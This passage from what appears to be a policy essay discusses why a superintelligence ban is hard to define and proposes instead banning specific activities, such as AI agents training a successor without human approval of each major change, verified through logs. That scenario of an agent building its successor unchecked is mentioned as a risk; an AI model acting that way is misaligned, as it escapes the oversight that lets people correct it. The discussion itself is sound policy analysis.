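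A ban on superintelligence has the same problem of definition, with less room for error. A regulator can't wait to test whether a system is superintelligent, because by then it already exists. The ban has to apply before that point, and AI's uneven abilities make it hard to say where. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system better than people in 80% of fields could be very close to human level in the rest or very far from it. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and call superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive of it.

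Legislators don't need to settle the dispute over forecasts if they ban particular activities. For example, they could forbid companies to let AI agents train a successor without human approval of each major change. Inspectors could check the approvals against the company's logs without having to measure intelligence. Such a rule would still restrict some harmless experiments, and a company could comply even if a tired employee approved everything.
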